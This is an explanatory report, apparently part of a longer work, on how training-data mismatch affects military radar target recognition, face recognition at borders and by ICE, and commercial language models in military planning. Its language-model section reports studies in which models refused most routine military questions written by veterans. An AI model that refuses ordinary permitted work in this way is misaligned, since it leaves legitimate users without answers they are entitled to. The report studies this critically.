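Across eight networks, background clutter made up between 27% and 50% of the total contribution, while test accuracy stayed between 93% and 98%. In four of the eight, clutter contributed more than the vehicle. Choosing the network with the best MSTAR score would have meant choosing ConvNeXt-Tiny, which also relied most on clutter, at 50% against 27% for the vehicle.

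Li and colleagues then rescaled the clutter at random so that its brightness no longer varied with the type of vehicle. The clutter's contribution fell, which confirms that brightness was one of the cues, but large networks still used the clutter's texture. The shares depend on the choice of replacement noise, so they are more useful as a ranking than as precise percentages.

Radar specialists already knew this. According to Shaya, Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well because MSTAR's two halves share the same clutter, and warned against applying the scores to real conditions. Papers reporting scores of 99% kept appearing for two decades afterwards.

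### Training on simulated images

A simulator computes how radar pulses would bounce off a three-dimensional computer model of a vehicle, and the resulting images form the training set. Its users choose the ground each vehicle stands on, so they can break the link between vehicle and background. They can also produce images of vehicles that friendly aircraft cannot fly around.

In 2019, the Air Force Research Laboratory released a dataset called SAMPLE to test how well training on simulated images works. It pairs about 1,345 measured images of ten vehicles, some of them from MSTAR, with simulated images of the same vehicles at the same angles. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes how its makers used photographs and notes from the original recordings to match the doors, hatches and equipment on the computer models to their actual positions.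 Networks trained on measured images score almost perfectly on measured images from a similar angle. An ordinary network trained on SAMPLE's simulated images scored 63.8% on the measured ones, about 35 percentage points lower.

*Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (Inkawhich et al., 2021) describes techniques that closed most of that gap by stopping a network from fitting the simulated images too closely. The techniques were adding random noise to the training images, switching off random parts of the network during training (dropout), and replacing fully certain labels with slightly uncertain ones (label smoothing). Together they raised accuracy to 91%, and averaging the answers of several networks raised it to almost 95%.

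Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, of the French engineering firm Scalian, objected that SAMPLE made the task too easy. An army that needs simulated images of an enemy vehicle does not have photographs of every hatch on the day of the flight. SAMPLE's makers had also shifted each measured image to line it up with its simulated partner, which requires knowing in advance which vehicle it shows. When the Scalian researchers removed the alignment and added variants of the T-72 and the BMP-2, accuracy fell from almost 95% to 66%.

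Camus and colleagues then built a harder training set with MOCEM, a simulator developed for the French defence ministry, and ordinary vehicle models from the internet. The models had the sort of errors an intelligence service might make. The bulldozer's blade was raised when it should have rested on the ground, the lorry was 40 centimetres too long and had no front winch, and a wooden log on the anti-aircraft gun had the radar properties of metal. They trained networks on the simulated images and tested them on measured MSTAR images.

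| Training technique | SAMPLE | Internet models | Internet models, with random shifts of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 23.5% | 43.1% |
| Adversarial training | 76.8% | 27.2% | 54.5% |
| Noise, dropout and label smoothing | 91.1% | 20.3% | 31.4% |

The best recipe on SAMPLE did worse on the harder data than using no technique. The two datasets differ in several ways, including the simulator and the range of viewing directions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the inaccurate models. It does show that a method can succeed on one simulated dataset and fail on another. Training had converged normally in every case, so developers without measured test images would have had no warning.

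Adversarial training was the only technique in the original set that worked reasonably well. It slightly changes each training image to lower the network's score for the correct answer as much as possible, then trains the network on the changed image. Accuracy rose to 75% when Camus and colleagues combined adversarial training with domain randomisation, which randomly varies the clutter, sensor noise, resolution and vehicle position throughout training.

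The Scalian team has since improved on that result, and its later experiments show how much accuracy depends on the simulator. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) fed the same vehicle models and materials to two programs. MOCEM looks for a fixed list of reflection types, such as plates and corners, while the newer Salsa traces rays as they bounce around the scene. Networks trained on MOCEM's images scored 80.6% on MSTAR, those trained on Salsa's scored 86.4%, and those trained on both scored 87.9%, which suggests that the two programs' errors partly cancel out.

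In 2026 the team changed only the ground in Salsa. With no radar bounces simulated between ground and vehicle, networks scored 77.9% on MSTAR. A perfectly flat surface gave 79.4%, and nine rough surfaces gave between 82.3% and 86.4%. The wetness of the simulated soil made little difference. The choice of ground model, which a simulator's makers might consider a minor detail, thus changed accuracy by up to 8.5 percentage points. SAMPLE's makers acknowledge similar assumptions, including level, empty ground and vehicles without dents or dirt.

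Choosing the best of the nine surfaces would have required measured images. Camus and colleagues instead mixed all nine at random during training, which gave 86.5%, as good as the best single surface. This randomisation covers only what the simulator can vary, and the team has not yet added trees, bushes or turning turrets.

The 87% accuracy is better evidence than the 99% that a network recognises vehicles, because the networks that scored 87% trained on clutter that varied independently of the vehicle and so could not learn which patch of MSTAR's grass belonged to which one. Their errors also make sense, since about one T-72 image in five in the 2025 experiment was misclassified as a T-62, a tank of similar shape and size. The test images still came from the same grassland, so the score is weak evidence of performance in a town or a forest. The team reports similar results on another radar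 and other vehicles, from a trial in which the developers never saw the test images, but gives no figures.

When some real images exist, simulated ones may be more useful as a supplement than as a replacement. *Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition* (2024) tested this with ordinary drone photographs of tanks. Adding simulated images to 508 real ones improved detection by roughly 10%, while training on simulated images alone gave poor results. Most of the real photographs in both the training and test sets came from the war in Ukraine.

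### Newer data: what happens when scene, angle or sensor changes

ATRNet-STAR, from China's National University of Defense Technology, is the largest public set of radar images of vehicles. A drone recorded 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to lorries, in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone terrain and bare soil. It used two radar bands and four depression angles from 15° to 60°. Liu and colleagues report 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this counts each image twice, in two coordinate systems, and that the real number is 97,375.

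Liu and colleagues tested ten networks, first on a random split of all the images and then on splits that changed one condition between training and test. ConvNeXt, which appears in the table below, is a general-purpose image network.

| Change between training and test | Training images | ConvNeXt | Best of ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 68,091 | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| Radar band (X to Ku) | 27,711 | 88.4% | 89.2% |
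| Polarisation | 24,361 | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle (15° to 30°, 45° and 60°) | 24,361 | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| Compass direction (a 60° sector to the other 300°) | 18,636 | 21.1% | 29.0% |
| Scene (open ground to city, factory and woodland) | 19,584 | 16.5% | 33.6% |

Part of each drop comes from smaller training sets. ConvNeXt scored 81.6% in a further test with 50 vehicle types, only 18,071 training images and no deliberate change of conditions. Compared with that score, changing the band or the polarisation (the orientation of the radar waves) made almost no difference, whereas a new angle or scene lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy by about 40 to 65 percentage points. The sensor tests were mild, since the same drone and radar system took all the images. Liu and colleagues have not yet tested a move from drone to satellite or to a different resolution.

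The score of 96% on the random split has the same weakness as the score on MSTAR. Shaya blanked out the vehicles in ATRNet-STAR and still got 63.3%, where guessing would give 2.5%. The random split also puts near-duplicates, images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions, in both the training and test sets. More variety in the data did not remove the background cue, because every scene in the test set was also in the training set.

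Relying on the background lowered accuracy when the scene changed. Shaya trained networks on the open scenes and tested them on the cluttered ones. A network that saw whole images scored 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8% on the new scenes. A network that saw only the background fell from 75.6% to 6.9%. One that saw only a square around the vehicle fell from 94.7% to 30.8%, so hiding the background improved accuracy on the new scenes by eight percentage points.

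Those eight points are small beside a fall of 74, but they probably understate the background shortcut's share of it. The square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle filled only 45 by 45, so about two-thirds of each "vehicle only" image was still surroundings. Much of the loss has other causes, though. Buildings and trees hide parts of a vehicle or add their own echoes to the vehicle's, and masking cannot restore the missing detail. This is covariate shift, and it calls for training images from cities and woods.

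Pretraining on more radar images did not solve the problem either. The SARATR-X network was pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images, while Shaya's ConvNeXt was pretrained on photographs. Both scored 99.1% on MSTAR, but with the vehicle blanked out, SARATR-X scored 79.2% and ConvNeXt 73.3%. Shaya suggests that pretraining on radar may have made the network better at modelling terrain texture, though the study did not test this. In the new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8%.

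Shaya also measured the effect of angle while holding the amount of training data constant. Networks trained at a single depression angle scored between 83% and 89% when tested at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. In a test at 45°, training at 30° alone gave 71.0%, while dividing the images between 15° and 30° gave 63.9%, because fewer of them came from the closer angle. An experimental US Air Force missile detector also failed when its viewing angle changed.

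Armed forces are likely to have images of some vehicles from every angle and of others, such as an opponent's newest, from only a few. To imitate this, Shaya trained networks on 30 types of vehicle at both 15° and 60°, and on ten types at 15° only. In tests at 60°, accuracy on the ten types was 9.0%. It had been 22.4% when the training data had no 60° images of any type, so adding 60° images of the other 30 made recognition of these ten worse. The networks assigned 89.5% of the images of the ten to one of the other 30, probably because every 60° image in training had shown one of those 30. Accuracy on the 30 types was 68.6%, and an operator who checked the system only on them would have thought it usable.

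The networks had no way to answer "unknown". Shaya proposes comparing the depression angle of each new image with the nearest angle on file for every candidate vehicle, and passing the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This would work without retraining the networks, and it would take almost no effort because a radar operator always knows the depression angle. No equally simple number measures how far a new scene differs from those in the training data.

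## Face recognition: from web photographs to borders and long-range cameras

A face-recognition system can report that it found no match, which Shaya's radar networks cannot do. Its operator sets a match threshold, which is how similar two faces must be for the software to report a match. The system's errors therefore depend on that threshold as well as on the training data. Developers train many of these systems on photographs from the web, but agencies use them at borders, in crowds and with cameras hundreds of metres away.

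### Templates and thresholds

Training starts with a large collection of photographs, each labelled with the person in it. WebFace12M, a research collection, has about 12 million photographs from the web. The network learns to sort the photographs by person by converting each face into a list of numbers (often 512) called a template. Training adjusts the network until photographs of the same person give similar templates and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. The developers then discard the part of the network that names people and keep the part that produces templates. The finished network usually works on people who were not in its training photographs, according to *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), the best-known test of demographic differences by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

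A wanted person therefore does not have to appear in the training data, but the network must have learned which details distinguish people and which differences, such as lighting, to ignore. If the training data has few faces from some group, such as Ethiopians, the network may give many of them similar templates, which tends to cause false matches. Missing conditions tend to cause missed matches instead. For example, a network trained only on sharp, frontal portraits may give a blurred face seen from above a template that reflects the blur more than the person.

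To compare two photographs, the software calculates a similarity score s from their templates and reports a match if s reaches the threshold T. This gives two error rates:

false match rate = P(s ≥ T | different people)

missed match rate = P(s < T | same person)

Raising the threshold T lowers the false match rate and raises the missed match rate. Most operators use one threshold for every camera and every person, so a modest shift in the scores can change the error rates a lot. Suppose the scores for pairs of strangers follow a bell curve, and the threshold is four standard deviations above the average. About 1 pair in 32,000 will match falsely. If strangers in some group score one standard deviation higher, the threshold is only three standard deviations above their average, and about 1 pair in 740 will match falsely, 43 times as many.

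Grother and colleagues describe police investigators who set the threshold to zero, so that the software always returns, say, the 50 most similar faces. If the person they want is not in the database, every candidate is false, and the outcome depends on the officers who review them. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, inspectors found that some British investigators did not know that search results were intelligence and not evidence. Users had also uploaded blurred images and images with several faces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. In one, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours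 over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

### A watch list and a large crowd

Travellers at a border turn and tilt their heads, unlike people who pose for web photographs. The ACLU of Maine, quoting a 2025 NIST study, gives this head movement as one reason border photographs are hard to match. Poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. Someone who expects a search may also look down or wear a mask.

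Watch-list searches also differ from training collections in that almost nobody who walks past the camera is on the list. This low base rate reduces precision, as it does for other detectors. False alerts also rise in proportion to the length of the list, because the software compares every passer-by with every entry. In an invented example, an airport has 100,000 travellers a day, a list of 2,000 people and a false match rate of 1 in 2 million comparisons. Each traveller is compared with 2,000 entries, so about 1 traveller in 1,000 triggers a false alert, or 100 a day. If ten people on the list pass through that day and the system finds eight of them, fewer than one alert in thirteen is correct.

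Uneven error rates also concentrate false alerts on particular groups. If a tenth of travellers belong to a group with ten times the false-alert rate of everyone else, that group will account for about 100 of every 190 false alerts.

A stricter threshold can greatly reduce the number of false alerts. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face-comparison software, reports nine false alerts from 1.38 million faces in a police trial in Western Australia, or about 1 in 153,000. At that rate, the invented airport would have less than one false alert a day. Even if the stricter threshold missed five of the ten listed people, most alerts would be correct. But the number of false alerts does not measure how many listed people walked past unnoticed, and a police force could reduce it to zero by setting the threshold high enough.

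### What NIST found in 2019

Grother and colleagues ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were police mugshots, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs and border-crossing photographs, all from US government files. Only the mugshots had race labels, so for the other sets the researchers used country of birth instead, covering 24 countries. None of the images came from the web or surveillance video.

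False match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On the application photographs, which were of good quality, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and the rates were also higher for children and the elderly. On US mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Most of the algorithms showed these differences, but NIST could detect no difference in false matches in the search algorithms of some developers, including the French company Idemia.

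Missed matches varied much less between groups, usually by a factor below three, and the ranking of the groups depended on the type of photograph. Black people had the lowest rate of missed matches on mugshots, while people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others on border photographs. Grother and colleagues connect the reversal to image quality, because police take mugshots using equipment and lighting designed to work for all races, and border posts lack such equipment and lighting. They also warn that the time between one mugshot and the next could explain part of the pattern. Either way, a buyer who had seen only the mugshot results would have been wrong about which groups the system would miss most often at a border.

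The measured false match rate also depends on how the test pairs are chosen. NIST cites a study for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in which pairing strangers of the same age, sex and race gave a false match rate about 100 times higher than pairing them at random. A vendor that tests on random pairs can therefore report a very low rate that is a poor guide to performance at a border where most travellers, and most people on the watch list, are young men from the same region. In that case the test data are unrepresentative, even if the training data are good.

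Two older studies that people often cite as evidence about face recognition tested software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, and found that it did badly on Black women. Such software sorts single faces into categories, so the studies did not test face recognition, which compares templates.

### Whether the training data caused the differences

Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. A likely explanation is that Chinese developers train on more East Asian faces, so their networks learn to produce templates that better distinguish among them. Grother and colleagues treat a developer's location as a proxy for the make-up of its training data, and note that research had reported the same pattern in 2011.

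This is still an inference, because NIST ran the algorithms as the developers submitted them, without access to the training data, and did not try to explain the causes of the results. Another possible explanation is that Chinese developers test mainly on East Asian faces and keep adjusting their products until false matches among them are rare. Training data also explains other differences in the study less well. Women had more false matches than men, even though photographs of women are common on the web. Young children are probably scarce in web collections, but their faces may also be more alike.

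A direct test would train the same network on two equally large collections that differed only in their share of East Asian faces, then compare the false match rates. The 189 algorithms differed in design, size and data, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of data. Training data probably explain much of the East Asian result, but the study cannot show how much of the other differences they explain.

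The remedy depends on the cause. More varied training photographs should help if the network never learned to tell members of a group apart. If it tells them apart adequately but the developer set the threshold using other people's faces, an agency can raise the threshold without retraining the network, although the system will then miss more true matches.

The evaluation continues, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page lets buyers look up individual algorithms in tables last updated in March 2025. For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000, using pairs of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It then reports the highest and lowest rates across five regions, five age groups and two sexes, and the ratio between them. If the rate for an algorithm's worst group were ten times the overall rate, that group would have 3 false matches in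 10,000 comparisons. NIST measures missed matches separately by comparing airport entry photographs with good portraits, using a stricter threshold set to give a false match rate of 1 in 100,000.

NIST now says that under-representation in training data can shift a group's scores, but that false matches arise mainly because faces are anatomically similar. Companies tend to advertise their overall rank. In August 2026, Idemia announced that it had come first in most scenarios of NIST's search test, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026). A buyer would still need the demographic table to see how much error rates differ between groups.

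### Recognition from a distance and from above

NIST's 2019 images were nearly all portraits taken close to the subject. BRIAR, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, instead aims to identify people from 300 metres or more, through turbulent air, or from towers and drones with cameras angled down by more than 20°, according to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025). Turbulence, which causes heat haze, bends light unevenly, so the eyes and the outline of a face look different from one video frame to the next. Camera shake also gets worse with distance.

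Hardly any suitable training data existed. According to *DaliID* (2023), collecting long-range data is extremely expensive, the most relevant dataset was closed to most academics, and the owners of an earlier one had withdrawn it. As a cheaper substitute, the researchers displayed existing face photographs on outdoor screens and filmed the screens from 770 metres away. This captured real atmospheric distortion, but not the changes in pose and shadow that occur when filming a live person.

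BRIAR funded the collection of real long-range footage. Its researchers photographed participants indoors in good conditions, then filmed them outdoors from the ground and from drones. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) reports a training set of 3,194 people, with about 211,000 videos and 665,000 images, taken at distances up to 1,000 metres and angles up to 50°. The set includes changes of clothing, but the participants had agreed to take part, so it is a weaker guide to people who are avoiding a camera.

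Distance lowers accuracy sharply. *Quo Vadis RankList-based System in Face Recognition?* (2024) tested a standard method on BRIAR footage, with the threshold set to allow 1 false match in 1,000. The method recognised 44.5% of true pairs at close range and 13.5% at the greatest of four distances.

FarSight, built by Liu and colleagues, does much better. It combines the face with body shape and gait, the way a person walks. For its face model, the team added WebFace12M to the BRIAR data because web photographs include far more people, while BRIAR includes the distances and angles. The table shows FarSight's results on video taken from far away or from above, with the face visible.

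| Measure | Face alone | Face, gait and body shape |
|---|---|---|
| Right person among the 20 best candidates, when that person is always in the database | 80.0% | 95.5% |
| True pairs accepted, at 1 false match in 1,000 | 66.4% | 83.1% |
| Listed people missed, when 1% of searches for unlisted people give a false alert | 57.1% | 44.9% |

The same system on the same kind of footage can thus score 95.5% or miss 45% of the people it is looking for. The higher figure assumes that everyone on camera is in the database and that an analyst will check 20 candidates each time. The test in the bottom row is closer to a watch-list search, but its databases held fewer than 1,000 people. A false-alert rate of 1% would also mean 1,000 false alerts a day at the invented airport. When the face was hidden or too small, the full system missed 69% of the people it was looking for.

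The contribution of the BRIAR data is less clear. FarSight's face model accepted 66.4% of true pairs, compared with 48.5% for the team's first version. The programme's training set had only 411 people when the team described that first version, according to *FarSight* (2023). But the team had also redesigned the network and added software to correct for turbulence. In a separate comparison, that software raised the share of accepted pairs only from 62.9% to 64.1%, so most of the gain came from something else. The published results do not separate the effect of the data from that of the redesign.

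NIST's 2025 test of face recognition in video used BRIAR footage and included commercial products. With one clear frontal photograph of each person on file and a false-alert rate of 1%, FarSight missed 32% of listed people, while two leading commercial systems missed 53% and 66%. The other BRIAR team in the test, from the company STR, missed 54%, so access to BRIAR data was not enough to beat the better commercial product. The programme's researchers had split the same collections into training and test sets with different people, but sites and cameras could appear in both. Any such overlap would favour systems trained on BRIAR, and FarSight's lead would then be smaller at a new location.

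### An airport system on American streets

Since May 2025, officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people they stop. The app sends a photograph to a matching service run by Customs and Border Protection (CBP). According to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*, the same systems check travellers at airports and border crossings. If the photograph gives no match, the officer can take fingerprints with the phone. Illinois and Chicago said in a lawsuit that the app had been used more than 100,000 times by January 2026.

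NEC, a Japanese company, supplies the face matching for Mobile Fortify. Grother and colleagues found in 2019 that one of NEC's algorithms was on many measures the most accurate they had tested, but they tested it on posed and official photographs, which differ from those an officer takes with a phone on a street in winter. The app also draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). When airlines use face recognition at departure, the software can limit its search to the people expected on the flight, as NIST has described.

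With a false match rate of 1 in a million, a search of 300 passengers would give a false match about once in 3,300 searches. A search of all 1.2 billion images at the same rate would give about 1,200 false matches per search. To keep false matches to one such search in a hundred, the rate would have to be about 1 in 120 billion. There may be fewer false matches in practice, because DHS says the app uses only some immigration data, and because some algorithms adjust their scores to the size of the database.

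In Oregon, ICE's facial recognition app gave two different names for one detained woman, and both were wrong. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports this from a CBP official's testimony. It adds that ICE had told lawmakers the app's results were a "definitive" determination of immigration status. One case can't establish an error rate, but it does show that the app's results are not definitive.

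In a statement quoted in *Department of Homeland Security intensifies surveillance in immigration raids, sweeping in citizens* (Burke and Tau, 2026), DHS defended the app as a source of "accurate identity and immigration-status verification" that "operates with a deliberately high-matching threshold". A high threshold is sensible for a large database and should make false matches rarer. But DHS did not say what the threshold was, and one that works for airport portraits may not give the same error rates on street photographs. If both Oregon names passed the threshold, it was too low for those pictures; if the app showed names that had not passed, the threshold did not protect the woman.

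A high threshold also produces more missed matches. These do little harm at an airport, where staff can check a passport instead. Burke and Tau report that agents stopped Luis Martinez on his way to work near Minneapolis and scanned his face. The scan found no match, and the agents let him go only when he showed them a US passport, which he had been carrying because he feared such a stop.

NIST advised in 2019 that a system's owner should know its algorithm, and would usually learn something by measuring its accuracy on the agency's own images. CBP owns the models behind Mobile Fortify, and ICE did not train, test or evaluate them, according to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, published in January 2026. ICE's entry lists the app as deployed, but its pre-deployment testing, impact assessment and appeal process as "in-progress". *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*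 (Anderson, June 2026) reports that DHS has planned to extend the technology to local police. More than 1,000 state and local agencies could be eligible, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

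## Commercial language models in military and intelligence work

The large developers of commercial language models disclose little about their training data. This puts soldiers and analysts who use the models in a similar position to the ICE officers who used a face-matching model that their agency had neither trained nor tested. Researchers have therefore looked for mismatches by asking the models military questions and counting the wrong answers and refusals. Leading models do well on exam-style questions about published American doctrine, but some refuse almost every question in a set that US Army veterans wrote to resemble common military queries.

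### What the models learn from

Developers first pretrain a language model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and computer code, adjusting it to predict each token from the ones before it. They then use post-training to turn the model into an assistant. They train it on sample requests with good answers, reward the kinds of response that customers prefer, and teach it to decline requests they consider dangerous.

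Pretraining text contains no classified reports, except any that have leaked. Published doctrine is available, but there is little of it. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,119 public documents from the US armed services and the Pentagon, totaling about 126 million tokens. A pretraining corpus of one trillion tokens would be about 8,000 times as large.

Military writing also uses familiar abbreviations with different meanings. In business text "ROE" usually means return on equity, while in a military order it means rules of engagement. A large model will normally pick the right meaning from a full sentence. A radio log or sensor report provides less context, because it may contain little except abbreviations, times and grid references.

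Languages and dialects that are rare in the training data have little influence on a model, just as rare weather conditions have little influence when a model is trained on images. Many dialects also lack a standard spelling, so the same word may be spelled several ways in the few examples available. The main military question sets and the foreign-policy benchmark described below are in English, so their scores don't measure how well a model would translate an intercepted call in a regional dialect.

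Post-training for civilian customers creates a different mismatch, called concept shift, in which the right response to the same question changes with the setting. A developer may want the model to refuse to tell an anonymous customer how insurgents usually hide roadside bombs, but a soldier about to clear a road needs an answer. Further training on civilian conversations would only reinforce the refusal.

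### Refusals of routine military questions

EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds language models for the armed forces, has measured how often such refusals occur. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 31 public models and three military ones. US Army veterans wrote the 221 test questions without help from AI. The questions had to be realistic and common, but also likely to provoke a refusal. Software searched the responses for phrases such as "I can't", and a second language model then classified each response that contained one as a refusal, an evasion or an admission that the tested model lacked the information.

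| Model | Answered | Refused | Evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI's small open model) | 3.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |

The remaining responses were blank or cited a lack of information. Blank responses, which made up 12.8% of the results for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, probably came from separate filters that a supplier can switch off for a military customer. Trained refusals are harder to remove because they are part of the model.

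The veterans chose questions that were likely to fail, so GPT-5.2's 95% refusal rate overstates how often it would refuse a soldier's questions overall. If one question in fifty were of this kind, refusals would affect about 2% of the total, though some of those might be urgent. The count of refusals and evasions may be slightly low, because a vague response counted as an answer if it contained none of the listed phrases.

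Refusal rates also change with settings and wording. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6% of the questions when it answered directly and 83.3% when it reasoned first. The researchers also used three other models to write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions. GPT-5.2 refused 80.5% of these variations, and DeepSeek R1 refused 8.9%.

Refusals were rare on another military test. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial and open models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. No model refused more than 1.7% of them. GPT-5 Mini refused none, although it had refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions.

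The difference probably comes from what the questions ask for. A typical ARMOR question asks what limits an attack that is likely to kill civilians, and offers three possible answers. Johns and colleagues had also screened the questions by hand for violent content to keep oversensitive filters from affecting the results. Even so, Claude 3.5 Haiku declined a few questions, apparently because of terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent". Each test set represents a different part of military work, so a buyer would conclude from the ARMOR results alone that refusals hardly matter, and from EdgeRunner's alone that GPT-5 Mini was useless to a soldier.

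### Doctrine, law and foreign policy

When the models do answer, they are often right about published rules. Accuracy on ARMOR ranged from 81.1% for the small Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, compared with about 33% for guessing. The models were better at picking out facts in a scenario, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing military advantage against civilian harm or answering questions about the treatment of detainees. Commercial models wrote the questions from passages of doctrine, with human checks, so a high score mainly shows that a model can recognise a published rule.

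SALUTE covers a wider range of subjects, with 973 multiple-choice questions drawn from US doctrine and ten years of defence news. GPT-5 answered 92.2% correctly without special training. On written-answer questions, it averaged 72.3 out of 100, as scored by another language model. Park and colleagues had used GPT-5 to discard questions that it rated invalid or too easy. This may have favoured GPT-5, since it was more likely to keep questions whose official answers matched its own.

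Foreign-policy advice is harder to score because there is often no correct answer. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the data company Scale AI therefore measured which options models tend to recommend. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) uses 400 expert-written scenarios on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one scenario, a country disputes a border treaty, and the model must choose between accepting the border and sending troops. The researchers turned these scenarios into 66,473 questions by swapping the countries' names, then put the questions to seven models from 2024.

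The models differed most on escalation. When choosing between two options, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended force to the United States or Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia. When the researchers added a middle option, such as a threat of force, Gemini mostly chose that. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B remained the most likely to recommend force, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were among the more cautious models.

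Some scenarios suit only certain countries, which could have produced a false difference between the countries. Jensen and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the scenarios shared by all five countries, and the results hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the training data may explain the pattern. For example, English-language text contains a great deal about American and British military interventions, and a model could have learned to expect more of them. The researchers could not test this because they did not control the models' training data.

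The models in the CSIS study are now old, so the results are weak evidence of what a current model would recommend. The method is still useful because it can reveal a tendency that no knowledge test would detect. A model could answer every question about the law of war correctly and still recommend force more readily to one country than to another. The ministry would have to specify what it wants from its adviser before it could test whether that tendency is a fault.

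### The US Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force tested AI planning tools against human crews in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Developers had a week or two to build tools that propose courses of action for a commander to choose from. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* calls the tools algorithms and "microservices", so some of them may not have been language models. The results are therefore better evidence about AI planning in general than about commercial language models.

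In the first round, held in April, people who used the tools made decisions seven times faster than people without them, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions as people did, with a similar error rate. The next two rounds involved different tasks.

| | Second round (summer 2025) | Third round (September 2025) |
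|---|---|---|
| Task | Match a weapon and platform to a target | Plan a whole operation, including routes, fuel and risk |
| Time for software | 8 to 10 seconds | Under a minute |
| Time for human crews | 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Usable options from software | About 70% for one supplier | 97% for the best supplier |
| Usable options from human crews | No percentage reported | 48% |

Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force told reporters that in the second round the software typically produced ten options while the crews produced three. The official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025), reports that the software produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams. The two figures may measure different things.

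But General Claude added that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives the example of a proposal to use infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, when cloud can hide the target from the sensor. More training data might not have prevented this error. If the tool had no weather report, or no rule linking cloud to infrared sensors, its developers needed to add what was missing. General Claude partly blamed the short preparation time and expected later versions to account for such factors.

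The number of options can itself be a problem. DefenseScoop reported that two suppliers each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 70% are usable, about 90 of every 300 are not. An officer who spent one minute checking each solution would need 100 hours to get through 6,000. Because the software ranked its solutions, the officer might check only the top few, and the useful figure would then be the share of those that worked. An Air Force colonel estimated that one correction to the code would have raised one supplier's share of usable solutions from about 70% to more than 90%, but that estimate did not come from a new test.

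The third-round results come from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *human machine teaming in battle management a collaborative effort across borders*. The rise from 70% to 97% may partly reflect rapid progress, since many of the same suppliers took part again, but the tasks were different and the 97% is for the best of several systems. The human figure of 48% appears to describe crews in general. Comparing the best of several tools with ordinary crews will favour the software even if the average tool is no better than the crews.

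Software with a 97% success rate can also produce unusable plans when it offers many. If each plan independently has a 3% chance of being unusable, a set of ten will contain at least one unusable plan about 26% of the time. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, said his team observed no hallucinations (invented facts) in the third round, according to Breaking Defense (2026). That is encouraging, but a plan can fail even if it contains no invented facts, as the infrared example shows.

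### What fine-tuning, retrieval and government versions can repair

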